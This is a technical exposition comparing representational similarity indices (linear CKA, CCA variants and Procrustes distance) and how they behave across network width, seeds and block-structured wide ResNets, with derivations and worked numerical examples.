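To interpret the curves we need to know p as well as n, and for a convolutional layer p depends on how the experimenters arranged the activations. Kornblith and colleagues never state the arrangement, but two of their remarks imply that they flattened the activations, giving each channel-and-position pair its own column. They write that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and every layer in their experiments has far fewer channels than that. They also note that the average-pooling layer of another network "has only 64 units". The convolutional layers just before it have 64 channels, so the remark makes sense only if those layers had more than 64 columns.

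If they also flattened the activations in the width sweep, the layer sizes follow from the architecture and the 32 × 32 images:

| Convolutional layers | Positions per channel | Columns at 16 channels | Columns at 4,096 channels | Channels at which columns outnumber the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 4,194,304 | 10 |
| 3 to 5 | 256 | 4,096 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 6 | 64 | 1,024 | 262,144 | 157 |
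| 7 and 8 | 36 | 576 | 147,456 | 278 |

In the first two layers, p exceeds n at almost every width in the sweep, so CCA would give every pair a perfect score if the activations had full rank. CKA does not have this problem, but the early layers that level off first also have the most columns, 28 times as many as the last two layers at the same number of channels (see the table). The number of columns could partly explain why they level off first, if unrelated layers score higher as p grows.

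The effect is probably smaller than expected from the column counts alone, because the columns are far from independent, since neighbouring positions in an image tend to have similar activations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the chance level of CKA to a representation's effective dimension (roughly the number of directions that hold most of its variance) rather than its width.

### Why CKA might approach 1

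There is a statistical reason to expect CKA to rise with width. The Gram matrix XXᵀ is a sum with one term per neuron. In the mean-field theory of very wide networks, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, which is the same for every seed. As width grows, the average of these terms approaches a fixed matrix. Wide networks trained from different seeds therefore have nearly proportional Gram matrices, and their CKA is close to 1.

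For a fully connected layer whose neurons are Gaussian draws, the score between two seeds is approximately

CKA ≈ 1 / (1 + (d + 1)/p)

where d is the effective dimension of the fixed matrix, defined as (Σλ)²/Σλ² over its eigenvalues λ. If d is 20, CKA is about 0.43 at 16 neurons, 0.75 at 64, 0.92 at 256 and 0.98 at 1,024. The neurons of the wide layer come from exactly the same distribution as those of the narrow one. The wide layer only contains more of them, and so gives a more complete picture of the distribution.

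This kind of convergence is real, because the distances between inputs do become more alike across seeds. But it does not require learning, since the same argument applies to random weights. Morcos and colleagues controlled for this by measuring the distance between untrained networks at each size. Kornblith and colleagues compared untrained networks with one another only in designs of fixed width, so their width curve lacks that control.

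Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, though. If narrow and wide layers differed only in how many neurons they sampled from the same distribution, a narrow layer should resemble a very wide one more than it resembles another narrow one, because the very wide layer would have little sampling noise. With d = 20 and 64 neurons, the formula gives 0.75 for two narrow layers, and the same reasoning gives 0.87 for a narrow layer and an extremely wide one. Kornblith and colleagues generally found the opposite, which suggests that narrow networks share something that wide networks lack. Their finding is also evidence against the proposal by Magill and colleagues that narrow layers learn different projections of what a wide layer learns, at least in image classifiers.

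In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) also found systematic differences between narrow and wide networks. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes most of the variation due to the random seed, but these averages still performed worse than a single wide network, a gap they call the bias of narrower width.

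Their results on representations nonetheless fit the rising curve. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers, which have shortcut connections between layers, in one pass through CIFAR-5M, a collection of about five million images. As width increased, the networks' CKA with the widest network approached 1. In transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the feed-forward kernels and attention matrices also became closer to those of the widest model.

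This comparison across widths also limits how much two networks of equal width, trained from different seeds, can differ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, so two networks that each score 0.99 against the same wide network must score at least 0.96 against each other. But the result depends on how training changes with width. Vyas and colleagues used the maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that even an infinitely wide network continues to learn features. They did not see the same consistency under the neural tangent parameterization, another common scaling rule. Repeated passes through the same training data also led to larger differences between widths.

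### Later comparisons across seeds

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* is the closest later counterpart to the 2019 sweep. It compared ResNets with 14 to 38 layers and width multipliers of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10, with ten seeds for each configuration. It used linear CKA with a debiased estimate of HSIC, averaged over batches of 256 test images. In a narrow 38-layer network, layers from different seeds were about as similar as layers within a single network. In a wide network, many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, a pattern called block structure. Across seeds, layers outside the block were still somewhat similar, but those inside it were highly dissimilar.

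This contradicts any claim that every layer becomes more similar as a network widens. The experiment suggests that block structure arises when a network is large relative to its training set, but size alone does not explain why the 2019 curves look so different. Kornblith and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 images to train networks containing 3 × 3 layers with 4,096 input and output channels, and a single such layer has about 151 million weights. Their networks were much shallower, so depth may partly explain the difference.

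There is less evidence from transformers, because recent studies that compute CKA across seeds tend to vary something other than width. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compared 30 seeds per training condition, which gives 435 pairs. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that similarity across three seeds rose with the number of training tasks; for models trained on two tasks, the lowest value was 0.89. Training on more tasks can therefore raise CKA between seeds without any change in width, which is another reason to hold accuracy and training constant in a width sweep.

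*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compares two pretrained image transformers of different widths, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/16-plus, and reports consistently high CKA between corresponding layers. The comparison used only 100 inputs, far fewer than the neurons in each layer, so some of the measured similarity may be due to chance.

A more direct test is possible with PolyPythia, a public set of language models with ten training runs at each size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) used five of these runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to study how far the models' predictions converge. Computing CKA between the same runs would give a curve of similarity against size. A curve for width would also have to account for depth, since the largest models in the set have more layers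 as well as wider ones.

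## How a few high-variance directions dominate CKA

CKA weights directions so heavily by variance that, in some layers, one or two of them almost entirely determine the score. Researchers have found wide networks that look alike under CKA because these directions recur across seeds, and others that look unrelated because the directions differ from seed to seed.

### Both eigenvalues count

The mean squared form of CCA adds up the squared overlaps between all pairs of principal components, with equal weights. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is the same sum with unequal ones:

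CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the first layer's Gram matrix, which equals σᵢ² and is proportional to the variance along component i. The primed symbols belong to the other layer. CKA multiplies each overlap by both eigenvalues, so if one component has fifty times the variance of another in both networks, agreement on it counts 2,500 times as much.

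In the rectangle example, the eigenvalues are 16 and 4 in one layer and 4 and 4 in the other. The squared overlaps are 1 for the shared pattern and 0.36 for the weaker match. Multiplying each squared overlap by its two eigenvalues gives 64 and 5.76, so the shared pattern accounts for 92% of CKA's numerator, compared with 74% of the sum in squared CCA.

The gap between a large component's share of the variance and its weight in CKA widens when a layer has many small components. Suppose one component holds 50% of the variance and fifty others hold 1% each. The squared eigenvalues are 0.25 for the large component and 0.0001 for each small one, or 0.005 for all fifty together. The large component therefore carries 0.25/0.255, or about 98%, of the squared-eigenvalue weight. Deleting the fifty small components gives a layer whose CKA with the original is 0.5/√0.255, or about 0.99.

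| What happens to the layer | Linear CKA with the original | Mean squared CCA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the fifty small components | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Replace the fifty small components with unrelated ones | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Replace the large component with an unrelated one | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The replacements have the same variances as the components they replace, and "unrelated" means at right angles to everything in the original. The last two rows show opposite patterns. Neither index is wrong, but reading 0.98 as "98% the same" would be misleading for CKA in one row and for CCA in the other.

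*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that when one component changes, the effect on CKA depends on the square of that component's variance, while the effect on an index closely related to Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself. That index would be 0.50 for the middle row of the table.

CKA could therefore rise with width even if no direction agreed any better across seeds. Suppose one component matches perfectly between two networks and everything else is unrelated. If the matching component holds 20% of the variance and eighty others hold 1% each, CKA is 0.83. If it holds 50% in a wider layer, as in the table, CKA is 0.98. PWCCA's weights have the same problem, but it is worse in CKA because CKA squares the variances. We can't tell whether this happened in the 2019 curves, because Kornblith and colleagues plotted CKA against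 width without the eigenvalues.

### Which directions two networks share

One test of where CKA's agreement comes from compares two networks of fixed width by multiplying each component uᵢ of network A, an eigenvector of A's Gram matrix, by the Gram matrix of network B. A's own Gram matrix scales uᵢ by λᵢ and leaves its direction unchanged. If B's matrix does roughly the same, the two networks treat that pattern across inputs alike. In this test, two CIFAR-10 networks agreed mainly in the largest components, about ten of them in the 64-neuron pooling layer before the output.

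They also computed CKA separately on the images of each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, using a wider ten-layer design, and averaged the results. The averaged scores resembled CKA on all the images. Differences between class averages can't contribute to a score computed inside one class, so the networks must share more than the positions of those averages. They must also represent the differences between images of the same class, such as two ships, somewhat similarly. The score within a class still depends most on the directions that vary most within that class.

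The method behind the count of ten can also understate how well small components match. Suppose a small component of A has an overlap of 0.95 with a small component of B, which holds 1% of B's variance, and an overlap of 0.3 with B's largest component, which holds 50%. Multiplying A's component by B's Gram matrix magnifies the second overlap fifty times as much as the first. The result points mostly along B's largest component, and its cosine with the original is only 0.36, even though the two small components match almost perfectly. The analysis is good evidence that the large components agree, but it doesn't show how much the other fifty or so differ.

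### Wide networks with a block structure

Linear CKA gives nearly the opposite result on width in the blocks of near-identical layers that form in wide ResNets. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* mainly used heatmaps with a row and a column for every layer, where the colour of each cell shows the CKA between two layers. In narrow ResNets the map has a checkerboard pattern, because activations just after a shortcut connection resemble one another more than they resemble those inside a unit. In large networks the block structure appears as a bright square, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages.

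Among networks with 38 layers, the block was absent at twice the standard width and present at ten times. It also appeared in deeper networks at the standard width, with 110 and 164 layers but not with 44. Training the same designs on smaller samples of CIFAR-10, with the classes kept in proportion, produced blocks in narrower networks. CKA was always computed on the full test set, so the change came from training.

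Similarity between seeds is low inside the block, but accuracy rose with width, from 93.8% for the 38-layer network at standard width to 95.7% at ten times that. If wide networks were more similar because they solve the task better, we would expect similarity in these layers to be high.

The debiased estimator might explain part of the disagreement with the 2019 sweep. The ordinary formula includes the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which compare each input with itself, while the debiased one sets them to zero and applies a correction. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that, on random data, the ordinary version is highly sensitive to the ratio of columns to rows, so it could add an upward slope to a plot of similarity against width. The difference between estimators can't explain the blocks, because high similarity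 within each network and low similarity between networks of the same size both appear under a single estimator.

The eigenvalue formula explains why layers in the block have high CKA within one network but low CKA between networks trained from different seeds. In these layers, the first principal component accounts for a large fraction of the variance. As that fraction approaches 1, every other term in the sum becomes negligible and CKA reduces to ⟨u₁, u′₁⟩², the squared cosine between the two first components, so the score depends on only one direction in each layer. Successive layers of one network preserve the same first component, which makes their CKA high. A network trained from another seed has a different first component, which makes CKA between the networks low.

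When the experimenters deleted the first component from every layer, the block nearly vanished from the recomputed heatmaps. The heatmaps of small networks, whose first components held little variance, hardly changed. The experimenters made this deletion only when comparing layers within a network. To learn about the effect of width, it would be more useful to delete the first component from two wide networks trained from different seeds and see whether what remains is more or less similar than in narrow networks.

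### A small group of images

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, looked for the source of the dominant component by measuring how far each test image lies along it. In networks without block structure, the distribution of these distances has a single peak. In networks with block structure, most images lie close to the centre, while a small separate group lies orders of magnitude further out than the median. These dominant images produce very large activations that all point in a similar direction.

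The dominant images in a network look alike. In one 164-layer network they had blue backgrounds, and in a second network of the same design, trained from another seed, they had white ones. The experimenters made solid-colour images by copying the top left pixel of a dominant image across the whole frame. Solid blue activated the first network more strongly than the photographs did, and solid white activated it much less. The pattern was reversed in the second network. So the dominant component reflects a real property of the photographs, but which property depends partly on the seed.

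Leaving the dominant images out of the CKA calculation removed the block, even though the networks themselves were unchanged. In three training runs of the 164-layer network, excluding the 10% of images furthest along the first component was enough, and in one of them 1% was enough.

Such networks score low against each other because different images dominate in each. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test images dominate in each network, with equal activations, and the two sets don't overlap. Each network's first component is then high on its own 1,000 images and slightly negative on the rest. The squared overlap between the two components is (1/9)², or about 0.01. CKA between the layers will be close to 0.01 even if the networks arrange the 8,000 images that dominate in neither identically.

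Changing the kernel changes how dominant images affect CKA but doesn't remove their effect. A cosine kernel ignores the length of activation vectors, but it still separates dominant from ordinary images because they point in different directions. An RBF kernel treats all distant pairs as about equally dissimilar, so dominant images count as dissimilar even to each other. Nguyen and colleagues found that the linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks. Excluding the dominant images removed the blocks with every kernel they tried. It also removed most of the difference between large and small networks in how the maps depend on the kernel.

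Their experiments use networks that are large relative to their training data, and they say settings with much larger and more varied data, such as language modelling, need separate study.

### Moving points without changing the answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, give a theorem about this kind of sensitivity. Take a layer's activations, make a copy, and in the copy slide some of the inputs a distance c in one direction. As c grows without limit, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

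(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖²/E‖x‖²) × √d

where ρ is the share of inputs that stay put, m is their average activation vector, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original activation vectors, and d is the effective dimension. In practice the limit is often small. It also doesn't depend on the direction of the slide, so it applies even when the next layer's weights are at right angles to that direction and the network's output stays exactly the same.

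A single outlier is the special case ρ = 1/n, because moving one input away from all the others is equivalent, after centring, to moving all the others away from it. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 20 and an outlier that started at an average distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.0004, so two representations that agree on 9,999 inputs would count as unrelated.

This is harder than the limit suggests. With the same numbers, a single input would have to be about 47 times as far out as a typical one to lower CKA to 0.71. When Davari and colleagues moved single images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they also had to move them relatively far. But if 100 of the 10,000 inputs move together, they need to be only about five times as far out as a typical input for the same drop. The dominant images in the block structure are such a group, so they are a more realistic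 concern than a single outlier.

Davari and colleagues also moved a whole class of images in a direction that kept every image on the correct side of the class boundaries. CKA quickly fell to zero, although a single linear classifier could classify both versions with over 90% accuracy. In an artificial test with two clusters of points, moving one cluster took linear CKA below 0.2, and RBF CKA with larger bandwidths also fell. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance did not change, because neighbours within each cluster remained neighbours.

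In their last experiments, they trained a network further to produce a chosen CKA heatmap while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. They could give the heatmap arbitrary shapes, such as a Christmas tree. A network with 85.9% accuracy still had 85.5% after they maximised the similarity between all its layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it.

Applying this method to ResNet-34 networks at two, four and five times the standard width, with the standard network's heatmap as the target, removed the patterns associated with width. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. A wide network can therefore have a narrow network's heatmap and perform about as well as it did before.

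It is less clear how much this matters for the width curves. The heatmaps compare layers inside one network, and those networks were trained to produce their strange scores. In the 2019 sweep, nobody optimised CKA, and every network went through the same procedure. Davari and colleagues write that the problematic changes may never arise in many applications, and they urge most caution where the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled. But when they inspected one of the manipulated networks, they found that training had pushed part of a single class far away from all the other images, although they had not asked for this. Ordinary training of large networks produces something similar, as the blue and white backgrounds show.

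High CKA scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared networks trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels with networks trained on random labels and with untrained ones. CKA was relatively high in the early layers for both comparisons, though the filters looked quite different and the layers were not equally useful to linear classifiers trained on them. In the width sweep, the similarity of early layers levelled off at the fewest channels. Some of that similarity may come from large-scale differences between images that almost any early layer passes on.

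*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recomputed linear CKA on 500 resampled sets of 10,000 images and found stable values for every pair of models. This suggests that individual outliers don't control the score, which should otherwise have jumped when they dropped out of the sample. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth needed 30,000 images to become similarly stable. Resampling is a much weaker test for dominant groups of images. If 10% of the images dominate a layer, about 10% of nearly every sample will dominate it too, so the score will be stable even if it depends mostly on that group.

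### Does the network use its high-variance directions?

One reasonable defence of CKA's weighting is that a network might give a direction high variance because later layers rely on it, in which case an index should weight it heavily. Kornblith and colleagues argue similarly that scale is consistent across networks and useful across tasks. The pooling layer fits this defence well, since the output layer separates ten classes and the two networks share about ten directions.

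Even a direction with very high variance may not matter to the network, because the next layer's weights can ignore it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyzes an extreme case in which two representations are identical except that one has strong, irrelevant noise in extra dimensions. The CKA between them is then at most roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the noise-free representation and n is the number of inputs. For ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1.

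Whether trained networks do this is an empirical matter, and the best evidence comes from an intervention by Nguyen and colleagues. They added a penalty to the training objective whenever a layer's first component explained more than 20% of the variance. The penalty eliminated the block structure, and accuracy did not suffer:

| Training data | Layers and width | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy with the penalty |
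|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 164, standard width | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38, ten times as wide | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38, ten times as wide | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 38, ten times as wide | 80.3% | 81.4% |

The differences on the full CIFAR-10 set are too small to mean much, but the table shows that large networks do not need one dominant direction to perform well. Networks trained with the penalty were also more similar across seeds, as were those that began from pretrained weights and those trained with Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes parallel branches during training. Large networks can evidently be about as similar to one another as their accuracy would suggest, and their lower similarity under standard training is associated with the dominant component.

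This doesn't show that an ordinary large network ignores its first component. The penalty produces a different network, which may have learned to do without a direction that the original relied on, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the penalty may affect performance in other ways. A cleaner test would delete the component from a trained network while it runs and measure the loss in accuracy. In a related test, the earlier paper removed whole units from inside the block, which had little effect on accuracy in the middle stage. Linear classifiers trained on successive layers of the block also improved very little from one layer to the next. These results suggest that many of the layers are redundant, but the component they all carry could still be useful to the layers after them.

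The defence also depends on low-variance directions being unimportant, which is false in at least one case. In the language model BERT, deleting low-variance components from a layer can noticeably reduce the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on that layer's representations, while CKA barely changes.

So the defence seems plausible for the layer just before the output in a small classifier and weak for the blocks in large ones. The convolutional layers in the 2019 width sweep could resemble either case. Anyone repeating the sweep could check with little extra work by reporting the first component's share of the variance at every width and recomputing CKA between seeds without that component and without the images furthest along it. Running an index that weights variance less steeply would also help, since two such indices can give opposite trends with width.

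## Procrustes distance and a worked case of disagreement about width

Orthogonal Procrustes distance gives high-variance directions less weight than CKA does. Schönemann solved the underlying mathematical problem in 1966, but early studies of neural representations mostly overlooked the measure. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, note that the SVCCA and PWCCA papers do not mention it and that Kornblith and colleagues left it to an appendix. Procrustes distance did consistently well in their tests of similarity indices. It can disagree with both CCA and CKA about the effect of width.

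### The best rotation

Take two centred activation matrices, X and Y, with the same number of columns. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that brings XQ as close as possible to Y. The squared distance is whatever gap remains:

d²(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖², over all Q with QQᵀ = I

Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q is the one that makes the trace largest. Let XᵀY = CSDᵀ be the singular value decomposition, with singular values s₁, s₂, … on the diagonal of S. The trace then equals tr(S DᵀQᵀC). The matrix DᵀQᵀC is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace can't exceed s₁ + s₂ + …. It reaches that value when Q = CDᵀ. The sum is the nuclear norm of XᵀY. Writing it as N gives

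d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2N

A layer with larger activations would be farther from every other layer, so researchers usually divide each matrix by its own length first. Then ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1 and d² = 2 − 2N. N now lies between 0 and 1, so d² lies between 0 and 2. d² is 0 when one representation is a rotation of the other, and 2 when every neuron in one network is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other.

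For the rectangle layer and the second two-neuron layer from the CCA example, XᵀY is diagonal with entries 8 and 2.4. The lengths of the two matrices are √20 and √8, so N = 10.4/12.65, or about 0.82, and d² is about 0.36.

### How much each direction counts

Linear CKA and Procrustes distance both use the singular values s₁, s₂, … of YᵀX. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of their squares, ‖YᵀX‖² = s₁² + s₂² + …, while Procrustes distance uses their plain sum. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* points out this relation and also says that CCA performs a similar alignment after rescaling every direction to equal variance.

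When component i of one layer matches component i of the other perfectly, its singular value is σᵢσ′ᵢ. A matched component with fifty times the variance of another therefore counts fifty times as much in Procrustes distance and 2,500 times as much in CKA.

Ding and colleagues compare the indices in the simplest case, where two layers have the same singular vectors but different singular values. The layers then contain the same patterns across inputs, at different strengths. Every canonical correlation is 1, so CCA finds no difference, however far apart the strengths are. The squared Procrustes distance becomes

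d² = Σᵢ (σᵢ − σ′ᵢ)²

and CKA becomes

CKA = Σᵢ σᵢ²σ′ᵢ² / (√Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ √Σᵢ σ′ᵢ⁴)

Each term in the numerator of CKA multiplies four singular values together, which is why Ding and colleagues call it quartic.

The rectangle and the square from earlier are a pair of this kind, with singular values of 4 and 2 in one layer and 2 and 2 in the other. Their CKA is 0.86, and their squared Procrustes distance is 0.10. The difference between the indices is clearer when one component is much larger than the other. Suppose the singular values are 10 and 3 in one layer and 10 and 1 in the other, so the smaller component has nine times as much variance in the first layer. CKA is then 0.997, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.037, which corresponds to N = 0.982. Both scores are close to 1, but N falls short of 1 by nearly six times as much as CKA does.

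The example layer described earlier had one component holding 50% of the variance and fifty holding 1% each. Replacing the small components barely lowered CKA, and replacing the large one barely lowered mean squared CCA. The squared Procrustes distance is 1.0 for either replacement, because each affects half the variance.

Other measures fall between CCA and CKA. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) fits the same target from each of two representations by linear regression, with a penalty λ on large weights, and takes the largest gap between the predictions over all possible targets. This distance is equivalent to a form of CCA when λ is 0 and approaches a version of CKA as λ grows. On pretrained image classifiers, the paper reports that it correlated surprisingly strongly with Procrustes distance for some values of λ.

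### Unequal widths and the triangle inequality

Q can rotate X onto Y only if the two matrices have the same number of columns. Klabunde and colleagues describe two ways to handle layers of different widths. One appends columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, which changes neither its length nor its Gram matrix. The other uses principal component analysis to reduce the wider layer to the width of the narrower one.

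The choice can change the distance substantially. Suppose we compare the layer with one large component and fifty small ones to a single neuron that carries only the large component. If we pad the single neuron's representation with zeros, N = √0.5 and the squared distance is 0.59. If we instead keep only the wider layer's first component and then normalise, the distance is 0. This problem affects comparisons of narrow networks with a very wide one, but not sweeps that pair networks of equal width.

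Flattening a convolutional layer lets Q mix different positions in the image, so two layers with quite different spatial patterns can count as identical. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) proposes rotating only the channels, with the same rotation at every position, by treating each combination of image and position as a row, as Li and colleagues did. The flattened distance also needs more data. It was still increasing at 10,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 test set, while the channel-only distance approached its final value sooner. A sweep that uses the flattened Procrustes distance on that test set could therefore make networks look closer than they are.

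Williams and colleagues also prove that the unsquared Procrustes distance, d, is a metric if rotations of the same representation count as one point. So d(X, Y) is zero only when X and Y are rotations of each other, it equals d(Y, X), and it is never more than d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y) (the triangle inequality).

The Procrustes distance from X to Y equals the distance from Y to X because every rotation has an inverse and preserves lengths. To prove the triangle inequality, we can rotate X as close to Z as possible, then apply the best rotation of Z onto Y to the result. The rotated X is then no further from Y than the sum of the distances from X to Z and from Z to Y. Those two rotations combine into one, and the best single rotation of X onto Y does at least as well.

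The squared distance can violate the triangle inequality. If X and Y are 1 apart and Z lies halfway between them, the squared distances from Z to X and Y are 0.25 each, which add up to less than the squared distance of 1 between X and Y. Williams and colleagues tested a fully regularised version of 1 minus the mean canonical correlation, which equals half the squared Procrustes distance because full regularisation removes CCA's rescaling of the directions. They found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, and for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image classifiers compared at their first layer. The angle arccos N is a metric too, so converting the measure to an angle also fixes the problem.

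In studies of width, the triangle inequality gives a bound on the distance between networks that were never compared directly. If every network of a given width lies within a distance r of a common target, any two of them lie within 2r of each other.

### A constructed family of pairs

The following case is constructed, not measured from trained networks. Two networks of width p share one pattern of variance p across the inputs. Each also has p − 1 patterns of variance 1 that the other lacks, and all the patterns are uncorrelated. The pair therefore has 1 + 2(p − 1) = 2p − 1 patterns. Centred data on n inputs can contain at most n − 1 uncorrelated patterns, so n must be at least 2p.

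The total variance in each network is p + (p − 1) = 2p − 1. The shared pattern accounts for slightly more than half of it at every width.

*CKA.* Only the shared pattern appears in both networks, so XᵀY has one non-zero singular value, √p × √p = p. (A factor of n − 1 cancels out of every index here.) The numerator of CKA is p². Each network's squared eigenvalues are p² for the shared pattern and 1 for each of the others, so

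CKA = p²/(p² + p − 1)

*Mean CCA.* The first canonical correlation is 1 and the other p − 1 are 0, so the mean is 1/p.

*PWCCA.* Suppose each neuron carries exactly one pattern, and take CCA's patterns to be the same ones. The shared pattern then has a weight of √p, its length, and every other pattern has a weight of 1:

PWCCA = √p/(√p + p − 1)

*Procrustes distance.* Dividing both matrices by their lengths divides the singular value p by the total variance, so N = p/(2p − 1) and

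d² = 2 − 2p/(2p − 1) = 2(p − 1)/(2p − 1)

| Width p | CKA | Mean CCA | PWCCA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.947 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.9995 |

Someone who plotted CKA against width would conclude that these networks converge almost completely. With mean CCA, the same networks would seem to end up with nothing in common, and Procrustes distance would show hardly any change. All of these calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Mean CCA gives the fraction of dimensions that the networks share, which is one in p. N gives the fraction of variance that a rotation can match, which stays near a half. CKA measures how close the two Gram matrices are to being proportional, and the shared pattern's squared eigenvalue far outweighs all the others. PWCCA measures the shared fraction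 of the activity, added up neuron by neuron.

The right index depends on which findings someone wants to generalize between networks trained from different seeds. A finding about the strongest direction would hold in both networks at every width, while a finding about a randomly chosen principal component would hold in both one time in ten at width 10 and one time in a thousand at width 1,000.

SVCCA could support either conclusion, depending on the threshold. At 0.99, it keeps nearly all the components, and its score falls as width increases, almost exactly as mean CCA does. At 0.50, it keeps only the shared pattern and gives a perfect score at every width.

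The variance of a shared pattern can plausibly grow with p. If every neuron responds with a strength of 1 to the same property of an image, such as its brightness, that pattern's variance adds up to p across the layer. Rotating the original layer gives the construction this form without changing its Gram matrices, so CKA, mean CCA and Procrustes distance stay the same. After the rotation, each neuron carries one unit of the shared pattern. In all but one neuron, the rest of the response is mostly a single unshared pattern, different for each neuron.

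PWCCA does change, because it depends on the neuron basis. The shared pattern now has a weight of p, since its inner product with each of the p neurons is 1, and each unshared pattern has a weight of about 2. PWCCA is then close to 0.32 at all three widths instead of falling. This value depends on the choice of unshared patterns, because CCA doesn't determine a unique set of uncorrelated patterns when all their correlations are zero. PWCCA doesn't rise in either arrangement, so this family can't explain the clear rise that Morcos and colleagues measured in trained networks.

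### Holding the shared variance fixed

The disagreement between CKA and Procrustes distance doesn't depend on the shared pattern holding half the variance. Let it hold a fraction f, and divide the rest equally among the p − 1 unshared patterns. Then d² = 2 − 2f at every width, while

CKA = f²/(f² + (1 − f)²/(p − 1))

| Shared fraction of the variance | CKA at p = 10 | CKA at p = 100 | CKA at p = 1,000 | Squared Procrustes distance at every width |
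|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

In the first row, CKA rises from 0.10 to 0.93 even though 90% of the variance remains unrelated between the two networks. The rise comes entirely from spreading that 90% over more directions. Each unshared direction becomes weaker, and because CKA squares the eigenvalues, the combined contribution of these directions shrinks.

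Large components dominate CKA, which raises a specific concern about how it changes with width. A wider layer has more directions over which to spread its variance. If a few of these directions are common to all seeds and keep a steady share of the variance, CKA can approach 1 as width grows, even if the share of variance that two networks have in common does not increase.

Procrustes distance avoids this problem, but it can still fall when only the weights change. In the earlier example, where the matching component's share of the variance grows from 20% to 50%, the squared distance falls from 1.6 to 1.0 even though no direction agrees any better.

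### What width sweeps with rotations have found

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* uses Procrustes alignment to study the effect of width. The experimenters trained ResNets and scattering networks, which are convolutional networks with fixed spatial filters, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They scaled the widths of all layers by a common factor that varied over a 64-fold range. To approximate an infinitely wide network, they used one at eight times the base width, and they rotated the other networks' activations to align with its activations. At every layer, the rotated activations converged towards a fixed limit as the networks widened.

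This is evidence that the finding on width holds under a different similarity index. The experiment differs from the 2019 CKA sweep, though, because it compares each network with a wide reference network rather than comparing two seeds at the same width. The triangle inequality partly makes up for this difference, because if both seeds' distances to a common limit shrink towards zero, the distance between the seeds must shrink as well.

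In the fourth layer of the scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10, which was typical of the others, the largest components had nearly the same variances at every width. The variances dropped quickly beyond a certain rank, and this rank was higher in wider networks. So a wider network seems to add smaller components to the large ones that narrow networks already have. This agrees with the suggestion by Magill and colleagues that a narrow layer captures only part of what a wide one learns.

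The paper's theorem on a single layer, which treats the neurons as independent draws from one distribution, suggests that the small components converge slowly. As the width p increases, the mean squared error in the entries of the Gram matrix (scaled by 1/p) falls at least as fast as 1/p. The guarantee for the squared Procrustes error is weaker, and depends on how quickly the variances of the limiting representation decay. If the m-th component has variance proportional to m^(−α), the error falls at least as fast as p^(−η), where

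η = (α − 1)/(2(2α − 1))

With α = 2, η is 1/6, and halving the bound requires a layer 64 times as wide. With α = 1.1, η is 1/24, and halving the bound requires a layer about 17 million times as wide. The trained scattering networks had a decay close to α = 1, where η is zero and the guarantee disappears.

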